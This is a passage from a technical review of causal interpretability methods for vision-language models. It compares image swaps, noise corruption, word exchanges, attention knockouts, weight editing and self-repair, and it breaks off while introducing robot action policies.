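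For questions about left and right, Salazar and colleagues used an even simpler donor, the same photograph flipped horizontally. Flipping changes the answer but keeps every object, and it requires no image generator.

Even a well-matched pair of images can't show where a model stores information if the patch covers too much. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, the study with the blue and yellow bananas, copied internal states at a middle layer from the run on the normally coloured picture, which changed three models' answers from the visible colour to the expected one. But the patch covered every position in the sequence, so everything after that layer was the same as in the run on the normal picture. The answer would have changed wherever the model stored the colour.

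### Random donors with a different answer

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) chose a random example from the same task with a different answer, rather than looking for closely matched pictures. Their five tasks included counting objects, doing arithmetic and recalling which sport an athlete plays. Each task had one version with a picture and another with text. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

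A random donor may differ from the original in dozens of ways, but Nikankin and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring each component's effect on the logit difference between the two answers. A component that responds to the background will score close to zero unless the background influences the choice between them.

Sometimes other details in a photograph reveal the answer. For example, if a player is holding a basketball, the model can name the sport without knowing who the player is. Nikankin and colleagues removed photographs with such hints. They also took the donors for factual questions from the same type of question, so an athlete was always replaced by another athlete. In the arithmetic task, every image was black text on a white background, so even a random donor differed only in the calculation.

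For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced more than 80% of the model's behaviour. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures, and the text and picture circuits shared only 18% of their components. As in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, they used the same kind of donor to find and test the circuits, so the 80% doesn't measure how well the circuits would do with minimal pairs.

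Nikankin and colleagues also ran an experiment without a donor picture. They noticed that in later layers, the states at the image tokens became more similar to those for the equivalent text. They copied these later states back into earlier layers and continued the run from there. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to the text versions.

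### Degraded copies of the same photograph

A donor can also be a better copy of the same photograph. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly for a clean photograph and wrongly for a blurred, noisy or darkened copy. They degraded the photographs artificially, aiming to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. While the model processed the degraded copy, they replaced the states at all the image tokens with those from the clean photograph, one layer at a time.

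In the first layer they tested, this repaired 92% to 100% of the answers. In the last, it repaired 2% at most. The *repair limit* is the depth at which restoring the image tokens becomes less than half as effective as restoring them where they enter the language model. The values for questions from the MMBench benchmark were:

| Model | Layers | Repair limit | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 10.0 | 31% |
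| Idefics3 | 32 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Mistral 3.1 | 40 | 15.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 13.0 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 | 48 | 26.4 | 55% |

For any one model, the limits for blur, noise and darkness were within 1.5 layers of each other, so moderate noise added to the photograph can give similar results to more natural damage. This makes it more likely that the problem in BLIP came from the strength or placement of the noise, although Bhutani and colleagues restored all the image tokens together, whereas Palit and colleagues restored single states in the question encoder.

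They also restored only some of the image tokens, this time inside the vision encoder. In the four models they tested this way, restoring the 12 to 23 tokens they estimated to be most important had half the effect of restoring all of them. When they restored tokens in random order, they needed 4 to 15 times as many.

These noisy copies keep the background and every object in place but damage information about everything at once. They can show how deep in the model it is still possible to repair lost visual information, but not where the model distinguishes a puppy from a goat.

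Photographs taken in poor light may also differ from artificially darkened ones. Bhutani and colleagues had 543 such photographs but no clean versions of them, so they had no states to restore. They could only replace the image tokens' states with those from a plain grey image and find the layer after which most answers survived the replacement. This layer was 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier for the dark photographs than for the clean benchmark images. Patching between natural pairs, such as photographs of the same room by day and by night, remains untested.

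### What noise is still good for

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) still used noise in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They studied why models report objects that aren't in a picture. If a model reports a knife in a picture of a kitchen without one, it is hard to choose a paired image. Adding a knife would make the answer correct, and removing the chopping board would test only the chopping board's influence. Adding noise to all the image tokens removes the visual information as a whole, so patching can show which components normally carry it.

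Noise also saves a lot of preparation, because nobody has to find or inspect a second picture for each question. Liu and colleagues used the same procedure on five models that receive images in several different ways, with 1,000 questions per model. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so there was always a rival answer for the logit difference. Adding noise of three standard deviations to the image tokens lowered accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. This confirms that the noise removed the information, but it doesn't rule out other effects.

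They identified two groups of attention and MLP components. Restoring the first group had more effect on questions that the model normally answered correctly, and restoring the second had more effect on questions where it normally reported an object that wasn't in the image. They also found that the first group pushed the model towards the right answer on questions it normally got right and towards the wrong answer on those it normally got wrong. The method itself probably explains much of this reversal, because patching restores what the model computed in the clean run, including when that run ended in the wrong answer.

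Their strongest evidence comes from ordinary pictures with no noise. They reduced the output of components in the second group, usually by half, and tested each model on 400 new questions. False reports of objects fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. The smallest improvement was in LLaVA, where false reports fell from 5.0% to 3.0%. When they applied the same reduction to random components in three of the models, false reports rose slightly on average. The components they found with noise therefore affect the models' behaviour on normal images, but this test can't reveal any that the noise caused them to miss.

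## Changing the question instead of the image

An experimenter can change the words that refer to a picture instead of adding noise to the picture or swapping it for another. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* to find where LLaVA-7B retrieves facts about the things in a picture.

They first tried the noise method of Meng and colleagues, adding noise to all 576 image tokens and to the words in the question that referred to the picture. They then restored MLP or attention outputs at one token position at a time, but no restoration brought the answer back, even when they restored ten layers together. The slides for a talk, *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models* (2024), suggest that the corrupted run was too noisy, since experiments on text usually add noise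 to only two to four tokens.

The number of tokens may also matter because, if information about a building is spread over dozens of image tokens, restoring one position leaves all the others noisy. But Liu and colleagues later successfully used noise on image tokens to find components that affected hallucinations.

### From "this place" to "Paris city"

Basu and colleagues call the words in a question that refer to something in the picture a *visual constraint*. For example, if the picture shows a film-maker and the question asks for one of this director's films from 2006, "this director" is the visual constraint. The year is a *text constraint*, which narrows down the answer without referring to the picture. Their method, MultimodalCausalTrace, replaces the visual constraint with a name so that the model no longer needs the picture to answer.

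One of their examples uses a photograph of Vinson Massif, the highest mountain in Antarctica:

1. In the clean run, the question refers to "this place", and the model gives "Antarctica" a probability of 0.86.
2. In the corrupted run, the photograph is the same but "Paris city" replaces "this place". The probability of "Antarctica" falls to 0.003.
3. In the restored run, the model again receives the question about Paris, but the experimenters overwrite an MLP or attention output at one token position with its value from the clean run. They do this for a single layer or for several neighbouring layers.

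Basu and colleagues measure the effect of a restoration by how far it raises the probability of "Antarctica" above 0.003. This measure could miss components that work against the answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

The questions come from VQA-Constraints, a dataset that Basu and colleagues built for this purpose. They report 9,700 questions with only a visual constraint and 650 that also have a text constraint, but the three parts they describe add up to only about 7,700: 5,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,500 about film directors and 1,200 adapted from the factual prompts of Meng and colleagues. GPT-4 marked the constraints in the general-knowledge and factual questions, and the team checked its work. The film questions with only a visual constraint all use the same wording, "Name a movie directed by this director?", so only the pictures vary.

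### Earlier layers than in the text-only model

For questions with only a visual constraint, the largest effects came from restoring MLPs in layers 1 to 4 at the referring words. Early attention layers had weaker effects. Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second vision-language model, based on Phi-2. They then compared LLaVA with a text-only model that has the same language backbone, using questions that named the subject instead of showing it:

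| | LLaVA-7B | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| How the question identifies its subject | Picture and words such as "this building" | Name, such as "Space Needle" |
| MLP layers with the largest effects | 1 to 4 | 4 to 7 |
| Fewest layers restored together to find an effect | 1 | 5 |
| Highest restored probability in the published example | 0.86 | 0.39 |

This comparison depends on how Basu and colleagues corrupted the text-only questions. They write that they applied MultimodalCausalTrace to both models, which implies that they replaced words in both. But the text-only questions contain no phrase like "this building", and Basu and colleagues don't specify what replaced the names. For text constraints in the two-constraint questions, they allow either noise or replacement. If they used noise on the text-only model, part of the difference could come from the corruption method, as it did in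 GPT-2 XL.

Even if they swapped words in both models, the swaps weren't equivalent. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Taj Mahal" changes one name into another, so a successful restoration has to bring back information about a particular building. In LLaVA, replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" changes a phrase that refers to the picture into a name, so a restoration might succeed just by making the model use the picture again. A fairer test would also give LLaVA the questions with names and swap the same names in both models.

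Basu and colleagues also conclude that LLaVA uses less "parametric memory", meaning knowledge stored in its weights, because restoring one layer was enough. For text constraints such as "2006", they had to restore at least six layers together, and the effects covered both early and middle layers. They take this to mean that such questions require more memory. But the number of layers restored is a poor measure of memory, because it also depends on how much the corruption changed and how much of that change a single layer can undo.

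### What the exchange can identify

Both runs use the same photograph of Vinson Massif, and its tokens come before the question in LLaVA, so their internal states don't change. All the effects the method finds start with the changed words, so it can't show where the model processes the picture before the question begins.

The clean state at "this place" could indicate that the question is about the picture, or it could already contain the mountain's identity. Copying either kind of information into the corrupted run might bring back "Antarctica", because later layers can still read the mountain from the image tokens. A large effect in layers 1 to 4 therefore doesn't show that the model has recognised Vinson Massif by then, or that it recalls the continent in those layers.

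An image swap would separate these possibilities. Suppose the question asks which continent a place is on:

| Run | Picture | Words in the question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Vinson Massif | "this place" | Antarctica |
| After the word exchange | Vinson Massif | "Paris city" | Europe |
| After an image swap | Paris | "this place" | Europe |

If the early MLP outputs at "this place" identify the mountain, copying them from the clean run into the run with the picture of Paris should make "Antarctica" more likely. If they only direct the model to the picture, the answer should remain "Europe".

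Basu and colleagues offer some evidence that information from the picture reaches the referring words early. They calculated how much each image token contributes to those words through attention, and the largest contributions came in the first attention layer, from roughly the last 36 image tokens. They suggest that these tokens may summarise the parts of the picture relevant to the question. But the first attention layer receives image tokens straight from the vision encoder and its bridge module, which never process the question, so any summary at that point must be the same for every question. Basu and colleagues also did not intervene on these tokens to test whether the answer depends on them.

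Experiments that kept the question fixed point to later layers. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) added noise only to the image tokens of three LLaVA-style models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used attribution patching to estimate the effect of restoring each component. This method multiplies the change in the component's output by a gradient instead of running a separate patch. In the text-only backbones, they found important components in early layers at the subject's name and in middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. In the LLaVA models, they found only the middle-to-late group.

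They also trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the internal states at the question's tokens. For the LLaVA models, these classifiers did poorly on early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. This doesn't completely rule out early recognition, because averaging over all the question's tokens could have hidden information present at only one of them. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) also found that, in the middle layers, critical information moves from the image tokens to later positions. Experiments with image pairs had highlighted the same layers in BLIP.

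The most likely explanation is that the early layers in the word-exchange experiment mainly process the phrase "this place", and that LLaVA identifies the mountain later. This may not hold for other models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Venhoff and colleagues found both groups of components, and their classifiers could identify the object from the earliest layers on.

Early MLPs can still influence LLaVA's answers when they receive the right information. Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the LLaVA models got wrong but their text-only backbones got right, and copied the backbone's early MLP outputs for the subject's name into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. So the early layers may be able to help recall a fact about a named subject, even if LLaVA doesn't recognise a pictured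 subject in time to use them.

An image swap suits questions about what the model detects in the picture, such as where it distinguishes a mountain from a city. It can't reveal how the model interprets "this place", because those words are the same in both runs. To study how wording directs the model to part of the picture, the experimenter can exchange words instead. Replacing "the man on the left" with "the man on the right" would be better than replacing it with a name, because the model would then need the picture in both runs.

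If the replacement is a name, the experimenter should also check that the model ignores the picture, because the fall from 0.86 to 0.003 shows only that the answer changed. Asking about "Paris city" with several different photographs would show whether the picture still influences the answer.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Basu and colleagues tried to validate their result by editing the early MLPs. Their method, MultEdit, changes one weight matrix W in a chosen layer. Let k be the matrix's input at the last token of the referring words. The method first searches for an output z that makes the desired answer likely, then changes W so that k produces something close to z. The new matrix is

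W* = W + (z − Wk)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

where λ limits the size of the change. Inputs at right angles to k produce the same output as before, which helps to protect unrelated knowledge.

They tested this on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 when they reworded the questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Edits that added facts about rare landmarks worked about as well. Edits to layer 2 worked best, but edits to middle and late layers also had some success.

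These results show that the method can change LLaVA's answers, but they are weak evidence about where the model stores facts. The formula doesn't require W to have held the fact beforehand, and it can work in any layer whose output still influences the answer. Also, in both tests Basu and colleagues were adding answers the model didn't normally give, so the chosen location may not have held a fact to replace.

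Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already tested the link between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in the language model GPT-J using noise, then edited each fact at several layers with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

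Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. The increase was small partly because little variation was left to explain. ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer they tested except the last, where it did worse. But they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% on average. This left much more room for tracing to help, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

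Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model builds up in others. They still think causal tracing shows which internal states carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. On this view, a successful edit adds no evidence about where the fact normally is.

Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a stronger conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. With a standard editing method, changing 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than changing 16 random ones, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random sets often did just as well as the chosen one, and both came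 close to fine-tuning the model without restricting the changes to particular heads. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, 5 were each enough to match fine-tuning.

Comparing a chosen location with random ones is therefore not enough if the editing method is weak, since the chosen heads may do better only because the method works better there. This study concerned truthfulness and attention heads, so it doesn't directly test the MLPs that Basu and colleagues edited, but the same problem could affect their comparison between layers.

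More recent results vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that write by filling in masked words instead of always working from left to right. In one, LLaDA, average tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked well in layers where tracing effects had declined.

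The location can even change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used causal tracing with three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and each placed the link at a different layer (12, 16 or 20). This is only one fact, but it shows why an average over many questions may not identify the right layer for any particular one. Basu and colleagues compared average editing success across layers. A stronger test would check, for each question, whether the layer with the largest tracing effect is also the easiest place to edit the answer. Even a match would show only that the two methods agree on where the answer can be changed. Testing whether that layer uses what is in the picture would require an image swap.

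## Two routes from image to answer

Salazar and colleagues used image swaps to find out how information about a picture reaches the last token of the prompt, where a vision-language model produces its answer. The information could go straight from the image tokens to the last token (the *direct route*), or it could pass first to the question's tokens and from there to the last token (the *text-mediated route*).

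The study covered three tasks: recognising an object, saying where one object is relative to another, and saying where a single object is in the picture (localization). Each task had 400 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes on a white background and a set of more natural pictures, mostly photographs. Three kinds of experiment on the main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, gave results that seem to conflict about which route matters.

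### Two pictures and one question

The first experiment patches between two runs with the same question but different pictures. Suppose the original picture shows a circle, and the donor shows a square of the same colour in the same place. The experimenters save the internal states at the question's tokens in the run on the square and copy them into the run on the circle at every layer. The image tokens still carry information about the circle, but the question's tokens now carry any information they picked up about the square. The model's answer shows whether it follows the image tokens or the question's tokens.

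For recognition, the answer followed the image tokens in 100% of the synthetic pairs and 97% of the natural ones (59 of 61). For spatial relations, it followed the question's tokens in 98% of the synthetic pairs and 91% of the natural ones. For localization, it followed the image tokens in every synthetic pair but the question's tokens in 90% of the natural ones.

Patching one layer at a time showed that information about spatial relations starts at the image tokens, moves to the question's tokens in the middle layers and ends up at the last token. Once it has reached the question's tokens, changing the image tokens no longer affects the answer. For recognition, copying the question's states had no effect at any layer.

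Salazar and colleagues suggest that localization takes the text-mediated route in natural pictures because the model must first find the right object among several. That is plausible, but the swaps also differed, since a single shape moved in the synthetic pairs while the whole picture was mirrored in the natural pairs. Adding a few irrelevant shapes to the synthetic pictures would test their explanation directly.

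The prompt also affects the route. Listing the possible answers in the prompt gave the question's tokens a substantial influence on recognition, but rewording the question without listing them made little difference. The pattern across tasks was similar in the 8B and 32B versions of the model, although the 8B version followed the question's tokens in only 79.5% of the synthetic relation pairs. It was also similar in InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, except that LLaVA used the text-mediated route for localization even with synthetic pictures.

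*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, the study with the blue banana, partly supports these results. It also patched image and text tokens separately. Patching only the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of answers in nine models, while patching only the image tokens reproduced most of the effect of patching all the tokens. This is consistent with a direct route for recognising colours. But the study patched at only one layer, so the information could still have moved to the text tokens in later layers.

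*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) paired each picture with a copy with the object digitally removed. It then patched individual attention heads from the run on the original picture into the run on the copy, in models including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Localization and spatial relations depended on largely different heads. This is evidence that the models handle the two tasks differently, but it doesn't show which route either task takes.

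### A picture of noise

In the second experiment, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random pixels and replaced the question's states with those from a run on the real picture, again at every layer. The image tokens now contain nothing useful, so a right answer means the question's states are sufficient to produce it.

The question's tokens were sufficient for recognition in 100% of the synthetic cases and 82% of the natural ones. With a black image and no patching, the model scored only 24.5% and 9.6%, so guessing doesn't explain the result. The tokens contained the object's identity, even though the image swap had produced no evidence that the model used it there.

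Some of the failures on natural pictures probably came from the noise itself. When a plain black or white image replaced the noise, recovery rose from 82% to 92%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 144. Noise may have caused a similar problem in the BLIP study.

The scoring also hides odd behaviour. For synthetic localization, the patched model's first choice of word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, although no shape was in the centre. Even on the original pictures, "center" was the first choice in 184 cases. The patched model still scored 100% because Salazar and colleagues considered only the four allowed answers, and the right one always ranked highest among them. The question's states preserved the shape's position but didn't restore the model's normal output.

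### Blocking attention between tokens

The third experiment is an *attention knockout*, which stops one group of tokens from reading another. An attention head calculates its attention weights from a score for each token it can read:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of each readable token)

Setting a score to minus infinity makes that token's weight zero, and the other weights increase so that they still sum to one. If accuracy falls, the blocked connection was *necessary*, at least under these conditions. The table compares all three experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B. Its last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a connection is blocked at every layer.

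| Task and pictures | Image swap: answer follows the question's tokens | Noise image: right answers from the question's states | Image to last token | Image to question | Question to last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3% | 82% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, synthetic | 98% | 100% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 91% | 95% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
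| Localization, synthetic | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, natural | 90% | 96% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct route barely affected performance, even for recognition. From this test alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model never uses the direct route.

Salazar and colleagues conclude that the three experiments test different things. A knockout tests whether the model needs a route, and the noise image tests whether the text-mediated route is enough. Only the paired image swap, they argue, shows which route the model uses in an ordinary run. On this view, recognition normally takes the direct route, and the model falls back on the question's tokens when an experimenter disrupts that route.

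The fallback seems to work in the other direction too. When the question's tokens could not read the image, accuracy on synthetic relations fell only from 100% to 89.5%, although the answer had followed those tokens in 98% of swaps. On natural relations it fell from 85% to about 50%, well above the 26% the model scored with a black image. Some information about the relation must have reached the last token another way.

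### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies used knockouts on LLaVA models and reached opposite conclusions. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and tested six types of question. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the last token to the image had little effect, but blocking it from the question's tokens to the image lowered the right answer's probability by about 60% in the first few layers and, for four of the question types, by about 21% around layer 10. They concluded that visual information reaches the answer through the question's tokens.

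Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested 100 pictures with questions such as "What is on the bed?". They stopped the last token from reading the image tokens that covered the object and its immediate surroundings. When they did this at every layer, LLaVA-1.5 kept only 67% of its original performance. They concluded that the model reads objects directly from the image. They didn't stop the question's tokens from reading the object, so their test couldn't rule out a second route through those tokens.

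Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used offered a choice, as in "wood or metal?", while Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects. In the image swaps, listing possible answers moved recognition towards the text-mediated route.

Salazar and colleagues used the same kind of questions as Neo and colleagues but got a different result. Blocking the whole image from the last token didn't reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, while Neo and colleagues blocked only part of the image and lost a third of the right answers. One possible reason is that their last token could still attend to the rest of the image, where the object was absent, and this pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Blocking the whole image would remove that competing evidence. The difference could also come from the models, because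 Salazar and colleagues' knockouts on LLaVA don't include these photographs.

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024), a third study, blocked attention from the model's answer tokens to the image, so visual information could reach them only through the prompt's text. Salazar and colleagues cite it as evidence that text tokens hold enough general information about a picture for the model to describe it. As with the noise image, this shows that the model can use this route, but not how much the route contributes when nothing is blocked.

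### Does the losing signal contribute?

The paired swap is also limited, because it makes the image tokens and the question's tokens support different answers and so measures only which signal has the stronger effect. In an ordinary run both support the same answer, and the weaker signal may still contribute.

Suppose the image tokens add 9 to the logit difference in favour of the shape they represent, and the question's tokens add 6 (invented numbers). The two effects simply add up, and the model never changes how it routes information:

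| Run | Logit difference, circle minus square | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on the circle | 9 + 6 = 15 | Circle |
| Question's states taken from the square | 9 − 6 = 3 | Circle |
| Noise image, question's states taken from the circle | 0 + 6 = 6 | Circle |
| Direct route blocked | 0 + 6 = 6 | Circle |
| Text-mediated route blocked | 9 + 0 = 9 | Circle |

This hypothetical model would reproduce the main results for recognition: the answer always follows the image tokens in the swap, the question's states are sufficient by themselves, and neither route is necessary. Yet the question's tokens supply 40% of the ordinary logit difference, and the model has no fallback that switches on.

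Salazar and colleagues measured recovery with probabilities, which makes such a contribution hard to see. In the example, the square run has a logit difference of −15, so copying its question's states closes 12/30, or 0.4, of the gap in logit difference. But this raises the probability of "square" only to about 5%, so the probability-based recovery score is about 0.05. Repeating the swaps with logit differences would show whether the question's tokens really contribute nothing to recognition.

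Salazar and colleagues acknowledge the competition, describing the question's tokens as a secondary source when the direct route is available. Their experiments don't show whether the model always uses these tokens or falls back on them only when the direct route fails.

The swap also can't detect information that the two pictures share. This may explain why it missed a route that LLaVA-1.5-7B needed to recognise shapes. The image swaps indicated that the model used the direct route and not the one through the question's tokens. But when those tokens could not read the image, its accuracy on the same task fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image.

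The two shapes in each recognition pair had the same colour and position. If LLaVA's question tokens pass the last token the location to attend to in the picture, that location would be the same in both runs, so exchanging states between the runs would change nothing. Blocking the connection, however, would remove the location.

Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this. In the early layers, most of the damage came from blocking parts of the picture that did not contain the objects in the question, which suggests that the question's tokens first absorb general information about the scene. But the effect was weaker in the 7B model than in the 13B model. The knockout could also have disrupted LLaVA in some other way, since its training never included question tokens without access to the image. Pairs of shapes that differ in position as well as identity would help decide between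 these explanations.

The experimenters also never patched or blocked the special tokens around the question, such as the markers that begin the model's turn. Information might travel from the image to the last token through these tokens. So although the swap shows that recognition doesn't depend mainly on the words of the question, the last token may not read the image tokens directly. Salazar and colleagues point out that the special tokens could also explain why blocking the last token from reading the question had so little effect on spatial relations.

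Blocking one connection at a time doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. If either route is enough on its own, blocking only one has no effect, just as with redundant inputs to a classifier. Blocking the image from both the question and the last token at once would show whether another route remains. If accuracy stayed high, the special tokens would probably be carrying the image information.

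### Backup circuits in language models

Researchers had already found a similar problem in language models. When one component is disabled, others often make up for part of the loss, an effect called *self-repair*. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. After they removed the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads did some of the copying.

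McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from another prompt. They compared the layer's own contribution to the answer's logit with how far the logit fell. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the loss.

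In one mechanism, a later attention layer increased its contribution. In the other, a later MLP that had been pushing against the answer pushed less. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a component that outputs x and a later one that responds to it. If the later one always outputs the negative of the first one's output, the total is zero whether or not the first component works. If it outputs nothing in the ordinary run but supplies x when the first component fails, the total is always x. Disabling the first component leaves the total unchanged in both cases, but only the second case involves a backup.

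Salazar and colleagues say that vision-language models show a stronger form of self-repair, because accuracy barely falls when they block a route. But McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in logits. A model can lose 30% of a logit difference and still give the same answer, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the repair was complete.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the model's three main name movers lowered the average logit difference between the right name and the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads, which was already 0.57 before the removal, rose to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held these heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so their response supported the answer.

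A backup that is completely inactive in ordinary runs looks the same as an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and look for heads whose effect grows. This separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The same comparison would also work for the two visual routes. If the text-mediated route is a backup, disrupting it should lower the logit difference much more when the direct route is already blocked.

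Mueller classes backup heads as *preemption*, a term from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same time, but in preemption Suzy's rock would break the bottle before Billy's arrived. Salazar and colleagues' account of recognition resembles preemption, while the invented model with contributions of 9 and 6 resembles the two rocks hitting together.

Some apparent self-repair happens without any backup component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads across ordinary text. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes more than making up for the lost effect of the head. Part of it, possibly 30%, came from *layer normalisation*, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division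 leaves everything that remains larger than before. They warn that other cases may also be side effects of pushing a model off-distribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that the response to a disabled component is already present in the ordinary run. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, and changed the signal in these neurons by degrees. On their scale λ, 1 is the ordinary signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component followed roughly a straight line:

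contribution = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 (invented values) contributes −2 in the ordinary run, +1 when the signal is gone and +4 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, but an experimenter who compared only the first two would think a backup had switched on. Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal, as in this example. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their connection to words about truth and studied only one task, so this may not explain self-repair in general.

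There is independent evidence that components oppose each other in undisturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. This happens on almost every token of ordinary text.

The method of Ahmad and colleagues could help settle how vision-language models recognise objects. Salazar and colleagues compared a real picture with another picture or with noise, so they tested only the two extremes. An experimenter could instead gradually blend the image tokens' states from one run into the other, measuring at each step how much the question's states add to the logit difference. If that contribution stayed the same, the effects of the two routes would be additive. A steady rise would suggest a response already at work in ordinary runs.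 If the contribution stayed near zero and then jumped once the image signal became weak, that would be good evidence for a fallback.

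## Crossing image and instruction swaps in robot policies

To pick up an apple, a robot has to combine the name of the object, which comes from the instruction, with its location, which comes from the cameras. Changing only one input can't show how a model combines them. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues crossed image swaps with instruction swaps to study this in three robot policies.

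### From images and words to movement

The three policies are *vision-language-action models*, which are vision-language models trained further on recordings of robots at work. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual inputs as one or more camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. The output is an *action chunk*, a short series of movements. MolmoBot, for example, predicts 16 movements at a time, and the robot performs the first 8 before the model runs again on new images.

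Each model has a *backbone*, which processes the images and the instruction, and an *action expert*, which produces the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into an action chunk over several steps (ten in MolmoBot), reading the backbone's internal states at each step.

The action expert reads the backbone layer by layer. In *MolmoB0T*, Deshpande, Guru and colleagues (2026) gave MolmoBot's action expert 36 layers, the same number as its backbone, and connected each to the matching backbone layer. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement for the second model, but its action expert reads the *keys* and *values* that the backbone computes for its own attention. A token's key affects how strongly other tokens attend to it, and its value is what they receive from it. The third model, π0.5, also passes keys and values to its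 action expert, and has 18 layers.

### Four inputs and three comparisons

Suppose there is an apple on the left of a table and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. Swapping the two objects gives a second layout, and naming the banana gives a second instruction. The four combinations should send the arm to these places:

| | "Pick up the apple" | "Pick up the banana" |
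|---|---|---|
| Apple left, banana right | Left | Right |
| Banana left, apple right | Right | Left |

This is the same two-by-two design used to divide a classifier's decision between image and text, but such a division would not help here. The outcome depends entirely on the combination of inputs, and changing both brings the arm back to the left, so there is no total difference to divide.

Swann and colleagues therefore described the combination as a small causal model and tested it by patching, an approach they take from Geiger and colleagues. The causal model has three variables:

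- V is the *layout*, which gives the location of each object.
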